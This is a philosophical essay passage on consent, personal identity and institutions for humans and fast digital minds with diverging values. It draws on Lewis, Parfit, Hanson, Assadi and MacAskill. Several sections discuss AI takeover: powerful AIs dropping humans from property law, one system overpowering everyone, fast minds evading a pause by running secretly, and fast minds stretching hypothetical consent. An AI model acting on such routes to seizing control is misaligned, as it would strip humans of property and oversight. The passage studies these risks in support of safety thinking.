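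John Danaher's "Axiological Futurism" (2021) proposes that researchers study future values systematically by mapping the values that people and their successors could come to hold. In "The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions" (2022), he and Jeroen Hopster argue that the prospect of a moral revolution is a reason to hold present values more open-mindedly. Correctly predicting in 1920 that fascism would spread would not have been a reason to become a fascist, so how much weight a forecast deserves depends on why the change would happen.

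Suppose we could reliably forecast that fast minds will come to regard ending a short-lived copy as harmless, as Hanson's ems do, and that a person today thinks there is a 30% chance that this view is correct. If the minds would adopt the view whether or not it is correct, because it makes labour cheaper, the forecast is no evidence for it and she should stay at 30%. If they would be twice as likely to adopt it if it were correct as if it were wrong, she should move to about 46%. Competition among digital minds would often make such forecasts uninformative, since it would reward convenient beliefs whether or not they were correct.

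### One generation's power over the rest

The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis feared that power to change human nature would end up with a very small group. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation shapes the next and limits the power of the previous one by rebelling against its traditions. Lewis imagined a generation that did both more successfully than any other, throwing off its ancestors' influence and using eugenics and scientific conditioning to decide what all its descendants would be like.

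Those descendants might have far better machines, but Lewis thought they would be weaker, because someone else would have decided in advance how they used those machines. Even within the master generation, a few "Conditioners" would decide and most people would have no say. The Conditioners would have stepped outside the Tao, Lewis's name for the moral tradition he believed all cultures share, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

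Among minds running at a thousand times human speed, a generation of 30 subjective years would pass in 11 calendar days. A master generation could arise and settle the values of its successors between one human election and the next.

Lewis's worry, which opponents of altering human nature often cite, applies just as much to people who would keep it unchanged. An institution might use stored copies of its founders to keep twenty-first-century values in force for a million years. The founders, who had themselves abandoned many eighteenth-century values, would prevent anyone from abandoning theirs. They would fit Lewis's description of the master generation even if they never altered a gene.

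Lewis could answer that passing on the Tao is different, because teachers who pass it on are bound by it too. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. But grown birds do not control where the young ones fly for the rest of their lives. Lewis also accepted that people could develop the Tao from within, and machinery that stopped every later mind from disagreeing would prevent that.

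Carlsmith's essay "On the Abolition of Man" (2024) disputes the idea that only believers in an objective moral order can avoid becoming tyrants. People who think that values are natural facts about brains can still care about honesty and freedom, and prefer persuasion to brainwashing. On this view, the Conditioners' theory of ethics matters much less than how they treat the people they influence.

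In a lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith (2024) traced the wish for such power to a distrust of nature and of other minds' values, similar to the distrust he explored in *An even deeper atheism*. He contrasts "yang", the urge to act and control, with "yin", or letting go, which usually requires trust. The wish to redesign later minds and the wish to freeze their values may both come from this distrust.

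If the present generation did nothing, chance and competition would shape later generations instead, so the problem would remain. Lewis's argument supports leaving each generation some power to resist the one before it, which means protecting the conditions under which values change. A permanent rule protecting open argument would still bind later minds to a choice they had not made, but they could argue against it.

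## What consent can authorise when values change

A change of values is harder to object to when the people involved have agreed to it. Suppose a woman has herself emulated, and the emulation willingly makes every later revision to its own values. But consent is permission that particular people give for a particular act over some length of time. The woman who agreed at the start may share almost nothing with the mind that lives with the result, and she may have had no idea what she was agreeing to.

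### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes how consent can go wrong one step at a time. In its example, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. He then accepts $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives.

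After careful thought, Gandhi might be willing to take five such pills, if 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95% and cares slightly less about pacifism. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with falling another five points, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people. He consented to each pill when he took it, but the original Gandhi would have refused the outcome whatever he was offered.

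Alexander's remedy is a "fence", an arbitrary limit that Gandhi commits himself to in advance. He could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The fence leaves him with $5 million and 95% of his reluctance. He would earn nothing if he refused every pill, and with no limit he would earn $100 million but lose all of his reluctance.

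The fence works only if the friend can enforce it. At 95%, Gandhi wants to take five more pills and then stop, which would earn him another $5 million. The friend must hold something worth more than that to him, so a threat to burn $2 million worth of property would not stop him. The friend must also act in time. A mind running at a thousand times human speed that took one pill per subjective day would go from 95% to zero in about two and a quarter hours, and a human friend could sleep through it.

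The effect of the fence, like that of the treaty on the speed of value change, depends on what it limits. A limit on pills would leave Gandhi free to change his mind about violence when somebody gave him a good argument, but a limit on how far his values may move would block changes brought about by argument as well as by bribery.

A far-sighted Gandhi might treat taking the first pill as a decision to take all hundred, since each later version of him will reason much as he does. He would then refuse it unless he already had a limit that would bind those later versions. This suggests that an editable mind's agreement to a first small revision is worth little until that mind knows what will stop the later ones.

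### Agreeing to something nobody can describe

Gandhi knows what the pills do, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014) the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where the chooser can't know what the result will be like. In her best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you are one. The experience would teach you something you couldn't learn any other way, and it would change what you care about. Paul thinks having a first child is often like this.

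The usual way to decide is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. Paul argues that you can't do this if you don't know what the outcome is like and would judge it afterwards by preferences you don't yet have. If your friends have become vampires and love it, their enthusiasm is weak evidence, because the change may have given them the taste for it. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

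People can plausibly consent to a transformative change if they knowingly accept that they can't foresee how it will affect them. Many have children without knowing what parenthood will be like for them, and hardly anyone thinks their consent is void. However, this consent covers only the risk to their own lives. A woman can let her emulation change in ways she can't foresee, but that doesn't give her the right to accept the danger on behalf of its neighbours.

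Emulations could gather better evidence than would-be vampires can. A woman could send one copy ahead and question it later. Its opinion of its new life would have the same defect as the friends' enthusiasm, but she could also ask whether it still keeps its promises and how it treats slower minds. She could check those answers against its behaviour and judge them by her own values.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden extends the difficulty to whole kinds of mind. He defines posthumans as descendants of humans, possibly artificial ones, that no longer belong to the network of people, institutions and technology on which humans depend. This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and Roden argues that humans may be unable to assess them before any exist. If so, nobody could give informed consent to creating the first ones or show in advance that they would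 be bad. Roden concludes that people who want to understand posthumans may have to help make them or become posthuman themselves.

That argument is less reassuring because the experiment may be irreversible. Roden defines posthumans as able to manage without human cooperation, so humans might learn what they had made only after losing the power to undo it. A whole-brain emulation is a less extreme case because it starts with human values that people can examine. It becomes harder to assess as it changes, though, so people can more reasonably consent to its first subjective decade than to its ten-thousandth year.

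### Weighing past, present and future selves

If a person's values will change, it is unclear which values should guide their decisions now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes meeting this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured parenthood. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of their values.

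Suppose a woman of 40 is about to become an emulation that will live for 10,000 subjective years. She can fix the emulation's attachment to her family or leave the emulation free to revise everything. Her past selves would rate the fixed life at 80 out of 100 and the free one at 10, while she rates them at 60 and 40. Her later selves would mostly like whichever life they had, so the fixed emulation would rate its own life at 70 and the free one would rate its own at 95.

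| How she sets the weights | Past | Present | Future | Fixed life | Free life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 33% | 33% | 33% | 70 | 48 |
| Every subjective year counts equally | 0.4% | 0.01% | 99.6% | 70 | 95 |
| A year's weight halves for every 50 years' distance from now | 30% | 1% | 69% | 73 | 69 |

The result depends on the choice of weights. If every year counts equally, the later selves outweigh all the others, and the free life wins if they rate it at 71 or higher. If a year's weight halves every 50 years, the fixed life wins narrowly, but if it halves every 100 years, the free life wins by 78 to 72. Someone has to choose between these rules before the average can be calculated, and the woman at 40 is the only one of her selves who can.

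The method also assumes that the ratings are comparable, but a 95 from a later self may not mean the same as a 95 from the woman. It matters, too, how the later selves came by their enthusiasm. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes in values can come from outside forces or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. A plain average would give planted enthusiasm as much weight as enthusiasm the emulation reached by careful thought. Pettigrew's proposal helps show what people disagree about, but it can't make the woman's decision one that all her selves have made.

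### The Russian's promise

The woman might instead try to constrain her later self. Derek Parfit's young Russian, who dreads losing his ideals, does this in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). Before he inherits his estates, he signs a document that will automatically give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self.

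In middle age the husband does ask his wife to set her promise aside. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, unless something such as addiction or extreme pain clouds their judgement. Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly, but the wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man and he is no longer there to release her.

This reasoning depends on Parfit's view that a person's survival consists of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which vary in strength. When these links are very weak, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. He adds that promises are asymmetric. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, because people can promise to help others. But if I promise that all my later selves will help you, you can plausibly reply that I can bind only myself.

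Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses that last point against the example. If the young man can't bind his later self, he also has no right to give away the estates, which will belong to that later self. Beck adds that the wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her. She may not even be the middle-aged man's wife, since marriage vows end at death and she regards the young man who made them as gone.

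Some of this isn't serious, but the objection about the land is sound. The wife's loyalty to the young man may be real, and it explains why she would feel that she was betraying him, but it doesn't give him authority over someone else's property. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one had no right to bind him, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from the promise. Beck also notes that losing one's socialism leaves many memories and traits intact, so the husband is probably somewhere between the same self and a different one, and keeps part of his right to cancel the promise.

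### An emulation after 10,000 subjective years

Now suppose the woman of 40 gives a friend a key that the emulation would need to delete its attachment to her family, and makes him promise never to use it. Ten calendar years later, the emulation has lived for 10,000 subjective years and asks him to use the key.

Beck's joke about the wife no longer applies, because the friend has aged only ten years. Parfit mentions in passing that if you change faster than I do, I may think that I am committed to your earlier self and that you can't release me. In this case, the earlier self may still be alive. If she is, she is 50 and can release her friend whenever she likes, but she can't easily explain why she should have any say over a mind that has lived 250 times as long as she had when she made the arrangement.

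David Lewis's example of Methuselah suggests how little may connect the early and late stages of a very long life. At 900, Methuselah has none of the memories, ambitions or character traits he had at 24, although each year of his life connects normally with the next. According to *Identity and Personal Identity*, Lewis thought that Methuselah would literally be a different person after about a century and a half. *Survival and Identity* sets out the theory from which this follows, that a person is the largest collection of momentary stages that are all linked to one another. Ten thousand subjective years would hold about 67 such people end to end, along with many overlapping ones. At a thousand times human speed, each would last about 55 calendar days.

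The change doesn't happen on any particular day. It seems wrong to deny that Methuselah at one is the same person as Methuselah at two, and likewise for each of the 899 pairs of neighbouring years. But if he were definitely the same person across every pair, he would be the same person throughout. *Identity and Personal Identity* compares this to gradually turning a table into a chair. A permission the woman gave would fade over the first months, with no date on which it clearly ran out.

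Parfit (1971) imagined similar beings before Lewis did. The everlasting creatures in *Personal Identity* have memories and plans that last only for limited periods. Parfit suggested that such a creature should call someone in its distant past an "ancestral self" rather than one of its own past selves. In these terms, the emulation would regard the woman much as people regard a remote ancestor.

Other philosophers think that the connection survives. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) points out that standard psychological theories of identity, unlike Lewis's, allow a future person to be you even when no direct links remain. In a case discussed in an essay on Big Questions Online, the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines living to 969, forgetting his family and losing his compassion. He says of that old man, "It's me, but so what?" The essay replies, much as Williams's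 critics do, that ordinary lives contain similar changes, since a man of 64 has no memories of being four. One reader noted that Kagan knows in advance that he will become callous, while most people know only that they will change somehow.

Fading links between the woman and the emulation weaken her authority in another way. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argues that it can't be irrational to care less about your distant future if less of what you are now will survive into it. Consent usually protects people because the person who signs will have to live with the result. If the woman cares little about what happens to the emulation in its 9,000th year, she is poorly placed to consent on its behalf.

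An emulation might have perfect records of its past, so its memories need not fade as Methuselah's do. But Parfit thought that changes of character seemed more relevant to desert than mere loss of memory, and perfectly recalling a love for one's family isn't the same as still feeling it. People may also be less bothered by losing links to their past when the change brings them closer to who they want to be.

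Research on patients with dementia offers a useful comparison. *Remaining True to Ourselves* discusses the view that a person's present outlook comes first for as long as she can value things at all, and that her former values matter only after that. The paper gives neither past nor present values sole authority. The emulation can clearly value things, so the friend should hand over the key on the first view, and should at least listen to the emulation on the paper's own view. If he has no evidence that something has damaged or manipulated the emulation, he should probably hand over the key. The lock may be useful as a delay, so that the emulation has time to reconsider, but the woman's consent can't justify a permanent lock.

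The same leniency should not apply to debts. If a mind became a different person every 55 days, it could borrow money in January and deny in March that it was the borrower, so nobody would lend to it. Parfit allows that later selves might inherit commitments, as people perhaps inherit their parents' commitments. A law could therefore hold a continuing mind to what it owes others without letting its earlier selves control what it cares about.

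### Consent on behalf of a species

Other people would also have to live with fast minds. Writing about cloning and inheritable genetic modification, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that neither one person's consent nor one company's decision is enough to authorise a change to the human species. They held that only a democratic body representing everyone on the planet should decide to alter a fundamental human characteristic, and they thought the United Nations was the only existing candidate.

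Annas and colleagues proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would require governments to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or intentionally modified embryo. No country could exempt itself from particular articles. They feared that creating a new human species or subspecies could easily lead to genocide or slavery. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the techniques would be illegal until supporters persuaded the world to allow them. They accepted that cloning might be justified in extraordinary circumstances, such as a catastrophe that left everyone sterile.

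The draft would not have prevented emulation, which involves no embryo or pregnancy. But its reasoning applies at least as well to emulation, because a society of minds running at a thousand times human speed would probably change the human situation more than any edited gene.

Approval by a world body would not quite amount to consent, however. If 60% of humanity approved of creating fast minds, the other 40% would still not have consented. Requiring everyone's agreement would let a single person overrule eight billion. A fair vote can make a decision legitimate even for those who lose, but legitimacy is different from consent, and it depends on voting rules that minds able to copy themselves could easily upset. A ban also needs to be justified to the people who want to be emulated. The case for a collective decision is strongest when the effects fall mainly on others, and weakest when someone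 wants a slow, private emulation that competes with nobody.

International bodies are slow, too. The United Nations conference that produced the Convention on the Law of the Sea ran from 1973 to 1982. Fast minds would live through 9,000 subjective years during a conference of that length.

Private choices could meanwhile settle, without a vote, whether unmodified humans keep control of the Earth. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes an imaginary country in which 51 small religions each have 1% of the population and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. If the believers let the government ban three religions they dislike, the atheists outnumber the remaining believers by 49 to 48. A majority in favour of control by unmodified humans could disappear in the same way if a few of its members, each consenting only for themselves, chose emulation each year and lost interest in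 the cause.

### Laws that lapse after nineteen years

Even a unanimous decision would come from a single generation. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not bind those who come later. He calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead within about 19 years, so he concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and other obstacles can keep a law in force after most people have stopped wanting it.

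A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences 19 subjective years in about seven days. If laws lapsed weekly, unmodified humans would have no time to debate the next ones, but laws that lasted 19 calendar years would bind the fast minds for 19,000 subjective years.

Jefferson's figure also depends on people dying, which digital minds need not do. Other events could end the founders' authority over them.

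| What ends the founders' authority | Subjective years | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Half the adults have died, at the human rate Jefferson used | 19 | 7 days |
| Newcomers equal founders, if the population doubles every three weeks | 57 | 3 weeks |
| Each founder has become a different person, on David Lewis's view | 150 | 55 days |
| None of these, because the founders live on with the same values | No limit | No limit |

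In the second row, copies count as newcomers, but a copy made after the agreement remembers consenting as vividly as the original does. Copying could therefore keep a founding agreement's support at 100% forever, while people who never signed it became a tiny minority.

Madison answered Jefferson that some debts, such as the cost of winning independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to pay. He also thought that making laws expire regularly would unsettle property and government, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly agree to it. Tacit agreement requires a real opportunity to object, which depends partly on how fast a mind runs. After a week, an unmodified human who has not objected to a law may not have heard of it, while a fast mind has had 19 subjective years to object. The fast mind's silence is therefore much stronger evidence of agreement, provided that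 objecting was safe.

### Consent that somebody would have given

Fast minds may not want to wait for human answers, and could argue that humans would agree if they understood. People already accept this kind of reasoning in some cases. For example, a surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly want to live and nobody can ask in time.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, even a weak one. He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. The surgeon's justification is that the operation serves the patient's interests by her own standards, and what she would have said is only evidence of those standards.

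When a person's values change, what they would consent to depends on which version of them we imagine asking. The original Gandhi would refuse to become a murderer, but the Gandhi who has taken 99 pills would hardly mind. A speaker who appeals to what "he" would agree to can therefore get either answer by choosing the version. Extrapolated volition instead asks what he would want with full knowledge and clear thought. That leaves the speaker less room to pick the answer, but they must still choose how he would reach that state.

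A fast mind could easily abuse the surgeon's excuse of relying on hypothetical consent in an emergency. It would experience a calendar week of waiting for a human reply as 19 years, so almost any decision could look like an emergency. Hypothetical consent is more credible when the person said something relevant beforehand, when the act is easy to reverse, and when somebody asks them as soon as they can answer. A fast mind could meet all of these conditions if it moved sleeping villagers out of the path of a flood, but not if it edited their values while they slept, because the edit would change the people it later asked.

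### Approval that somebody designed

Designers could rely on future people's approval instead of asking present people. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), an animal bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends its own shoulder. One diner is horrified, but another points out that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

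The second diner has a point, since the animal really does want to be eaten. And consent doesn't require a mind to have chosen its own desires, because no human has done that. But parents can't arrange for a child to approve of one particular plan, and children often rebel. The animal's designers, by contrast, chose the plan first and then made a mind that would accept it.

Consent normally gives permission and provides evidence that an arrangement suits the person who agrees. Approval that designers have built into a digital mind is poor evidence of this, and they can test how poor by offering copies of the mind a much worse arrangement. Suppose 98 of 100 copies accept pleasant, well-paid work, and 97 of another 100 accept the same work unpaid, followed by deletion. Their approval hardly depends on what they are approving, so it is almost no evidence in favour of either offer.

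Selection can produce the same result without any design. An employer might ask a thousand emulations for permission to end them after one day's work. If 999 refuse and one agrees, the employer can make a million copies of that one and report unanimous consent. Each copy may sincerely consent for itself, but the employer has counted one opinion a million times and left out the 999 refusals.

Permission also can't authorise a decision that has already been made. A designed mind that is content can allow its employer to keep it on, if it could refuse without penalty, but it can't authorise the decision to create it with the wishes that make it content. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza therefore argue that anyone who designs minds with human-like moral status should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore and revise their values. This would make the minds' later agreement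 worth more, but also less certain.

Fast minds could also influence what unmodified humans agree to. During a conversation, a fast mind could test arguments on simulated audiences and give each listener the version most likely to work. Before anyone relies on the humans' agreement, an independent group could present a plainly worse proposal to a separate sample of people, argue for it just as skilfully, and see whether they refuse.

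## Institutions for minds with different speeds and values

Humans and fast minds may have to share a solar system even if neither can meaningfully consent to what the other becomes. The main proposals for sharing it do not require either side to adopt the other's values, but each depends on some other condition that may be hard to maintain.

| Proposal | What it requires | What it protects | How it could fail if values keep diverging |
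|---|---|---|---|
| A common law of property | Laws that fast minds also need among themselves | Humans' lives, land and savings | Fast minds keep the law for one another and drop humans from it |
| Postponing final choices | A way to stop anyone acting early | The chance to correct mistakes | The parties are further apart when the pause ends |
| Division and trade | Borders and contracts that hold | Room for each group to live by its own values | Groups stop needing one another, or threaten what the others love |
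| Shared political rights | Rules for counting copies and fast minds | A say in common decisions | One side permanently outvotes the other |

### Law in place of shared values

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. Most would look for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Hardly any would choose by looking up the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. Retirees could ignore whether a place wanted their skills, and Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once machines are vastly more capable. Humans will have little to sell, but they can live on their investments as long as the machines respect property.

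In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson argued that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who want very different things. These methods require the other party to behave predictably and speak a language people can translate, but they don't require shared values.

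He accepts that richer minds might outbid humans for scarce things, such as land with a sea view. This problem is worse when buyers have similar tastes, so diverging values would reduce competition for sea views. But minds with almost any values can use matter and energy, and a mind that wants computronium would want the land regardless of its view.

Hanson also recommends that humans and machines live intermingled, so that alliances cut across the two groups, and that machines settle disputes among themselves with the same institutions they use with humans. The difference in speed makes both difficult. A lawsuit that takes a human court one year would take 1,000 subjective years for minds running at a thousand times human speed, so they would want much faster courts for their own disputes. If only cases involving humans went to the slow courts, the fast minds could close those courts without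 disrupting the law they use among themselves.

Katja Grace agrees with Hanson that law will probably get more attention than values, but she adds that a powerful mind that wanted you to have what you want would be far better for you than one that merely traded with you. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a mind cleverer than they are has the values its makers claim. They can check much more easily whether it follows a simple rule, which is how people already deal with large companies. Her argument assumes that AI improves step by step and that for a long time no single system overpowers everyone else. If one system did so almost at once, its values would matter most, because nobody could make it follow the rules.

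### Why the strong might respect the weak

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, gives a reason for machines to respect human property even when they could easily take it, and illustrates it with Alaska. Excluding federal property, the state is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. Assadi thinks sympathy for Alaskans is part of what stops them, but the larger reason is that owners everywhere would wonder who was next and stop investing. Russia's economy fared badly after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

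On this argument, even an AI that wanted only paperclips might do better by working, investing and buying paperclips than by joining a risky revolution. But it would need property to lose, so Assadi wants AIs to have property rights too. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides make many small deals that benefit both. Assadi points out that their proposal, unlike his, assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, so his suits a world of retired humans better.

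Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book. They think AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. AIs may also be able to inspect one another's minds, and then they wouldn't have to judge whether to trust another AI by how it treats humans.

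One thought experiment illustrates how unstable human ownership might be. In it, a city's laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice, which vote by running over a board with options written on it. People would predictably end up in charge, though nobody could predict the date of the revolution.

Assadi's best reply is that large differences in sophistication don't lead to theft inside a shared legal system. Amazon has far better lawyers and software than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his cart. He thinks the worst seizures happened when two separate societies met suddenly. In 19th-century Tasmania, colonists found no native authority to negotiate with and killed or removed the whole population. So he expects property rights to protect humans if many different AIs join human organisations gradually. He concedes that this protection could fail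 if one AI overtakes everyone, if AIs coordinate almost perfectly, or if "AIs only" becomes the obvious place to draw the line. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%, but the argument should not rest on that number because he derives it from very noisy data.

The dispute is about whether humans will take part in fast minds' commerce, as an ice cream seller takes part in human commerce, or be left out of it, as mice are left out of ours. Fast minds might exclude humans from firms and markets because humans are slow, without any hostility towards them.

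Carlsmith doubts that law would bind minds holding most of the hard power, but his later essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is the paperclip maximiser) suggests that some concern for others might. It considers Yudkowsky's picture, in which only power and ethics make anyone respect a boundary. It then imagines a kind, law-abiding human sect whose members spend their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. People can therefore live alongside neighbours with very strange values, provided those neighbours give some weight to what others want.

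Hanson's approach thus still needs one thin shared value if power becomes lopsided, and that value can drift like any other. Suppose the fast minds live about 1,000 subjective years per calendar year and have a 1-in-10,000 chance in each subjective year of deciding that the law no longer covers humans. Humans would then have about a 90% chance of keeping their property for one calendar year, but about a 1-in-3,000 chance of keeping it for 80. Raising the 80-year chance to 90% would require a risk of about 1 in 760,000 per subjective year. The calculation overstates the danger if such decisions depend on outside events rather than on subjective time, but it shows how reliable the law's protection would have to be.

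### A pause for reflection

Humans could also try to settle what the future should be like before anyone does something irreversible. In *The Precipice* (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*), Toby Ord imagines a Long Reflection, a time when humanity has made itself safe from extinction and can consider at leisure which future would be best. The estimates of how long it should last that Hanson (2021) collects in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* range from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years in an interview with MacAskill.

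Hanson dislikes the idea of pausing all practically irreversible change for centuries. He argues that many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing them would require controlling ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing a nuclear war requires stopping only a few exceptional acts. He thinks any body with that much control would be a world government. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

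The pause could forbid only steps that are irreversible in principle and let fashions, cities and technologies change as usual, which would require much less control. But almost any change short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort, so somebody would have to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before it is forbidden, and that decision would give them great power over everyone else.

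*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the pause. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so they should go through a long process of fixing such flaws before building powerful AI. This would avoid the problem of fast minds during the pause, but everyone capable of building them would have to wait.

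### Whose clock the pause would follow

If fast minds already exist, a reflection paced for humans would be very long for them. At a thousand times human speed, a reflection of 10,000 calendar years would last ten million subjective years, and even a ten-year pause would last 10,000. In the random walk described earlier, with no pull on anyone's values, humans would typically move about 3 units from their starting point in ten calendar years, and fast minds would move about 100. By the end of the pause, the two sides might no longer be able to discuss a settlement.

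One remedy is to run every digital mind at human speed until the reflection is over. The fast minds would have to give up nearly all of the life they could have had in that time. Cheating would also bring a large advantage, since anyone who secretly ran a mind at full speed for a week would gain 19 subjective years of planning.

Another option is to let the fast minds do the reflecting. MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that reflection must take a long time, since superintelligent AI could do so much thinking in a few calendar years. But humans would then have to take most of the conclusions on trust, and the minds that reached them would have been changing as they reflected.

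The most practical arrangement would leave minds alone and restrict what they can do to the physical world. The authorities might forbid anyone to launch a starship or take apart a planet without agreement from both groups. Rockets and mines can't be built a thousand times faster just because their designers think a thousand times faster, so human inspectors would have some chance of noticing a violation. This would keep options open for both groups, but it would not bring their values any closer, and it would do little against a weapon small enough to build in secret.

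### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one example of this broader goal. He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who does not yet know what they want to do. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks a final destination and has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many arrive together.

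He suggests things that would help a society whatever its goals, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and gain from trade. He adds conditions for choosing a direction well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect, and helping better arguments win.

The notes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define viatopia more exactly. Its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for the future's expected value is on a roughly comparable scale, society would have to improve its prospects at least fivefold to qualify.

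Viatopia suits minds with diverging values better than a single plan does, since abundance and peace are useful to nearly all of them. The conditions for steering are less neutral, because minds that disagree about how to reflect would also disagree about which arguments are better. MacAskill also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so they would bind later minds that had no say in them. A reader of the newsletter suggested that society should never settle on a final answer, even after aeons. That would avoid a final decision in which one side wins, but people would never use any resources they had set aside for the best future.

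### Trade between value systems

Groups that never agree might still make each other better off. In their Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of "moral trade". Annie wants more people to recycle, while Bob is mainly bothered by litter. If he agrees to recycle and she agrees to stop dropping litter, both will think the world has improved.

The possible gains are much larger when groups are dividing galaxies. Most people might want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets almost everything it wanted. Sometimes the same resources could also satisfy both groups. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful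 and wise.

Divergent values may make trade easier, at least while one side's wants are modest. Two groups that both value worship but serve different gods have little to offer each other, because nobody can worship both at once, whereas either could trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment. Trade becomes much harder when both sides want to fill as much of the universe as possible with what they value most, since every galaxy one side gets is a loss to the other.

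A bargain made early could require fewer resources than the same bargain made later, and for fast minds "later" might be next month. Many people today would be satisfied with comfort, safety and a share of the new wealth. Once they are enormously rich, any further wishes may be for things without limit, such as more galaxies.

### How threats spoil a bargain

The same differences that make trade possible also make extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

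Threats that people do carry out could be worse. If a unit of resources does 100 times as much harm when spent on cruelty as it does good when spent well, then spending 1% of all resources on cruelty slightly more than cancels the good done by the other 99%. Some moral views would give suffering that much weight. On others, suffering may take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

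Digital minds would make threats easier because a single computer could hold many hostages and make them suffer at high speed. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need a way to inspect any hardware that can hold such minds, including private computers. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. If its code were open source, each side could check how it worked. Unmodified humans would probably need help checking the code, and they would have to trust the helper.

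Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and that little public work on threats exists because discussing them can make them more likely. They doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, which makes their hope for compromise fragile.

### Reserving a share for humans

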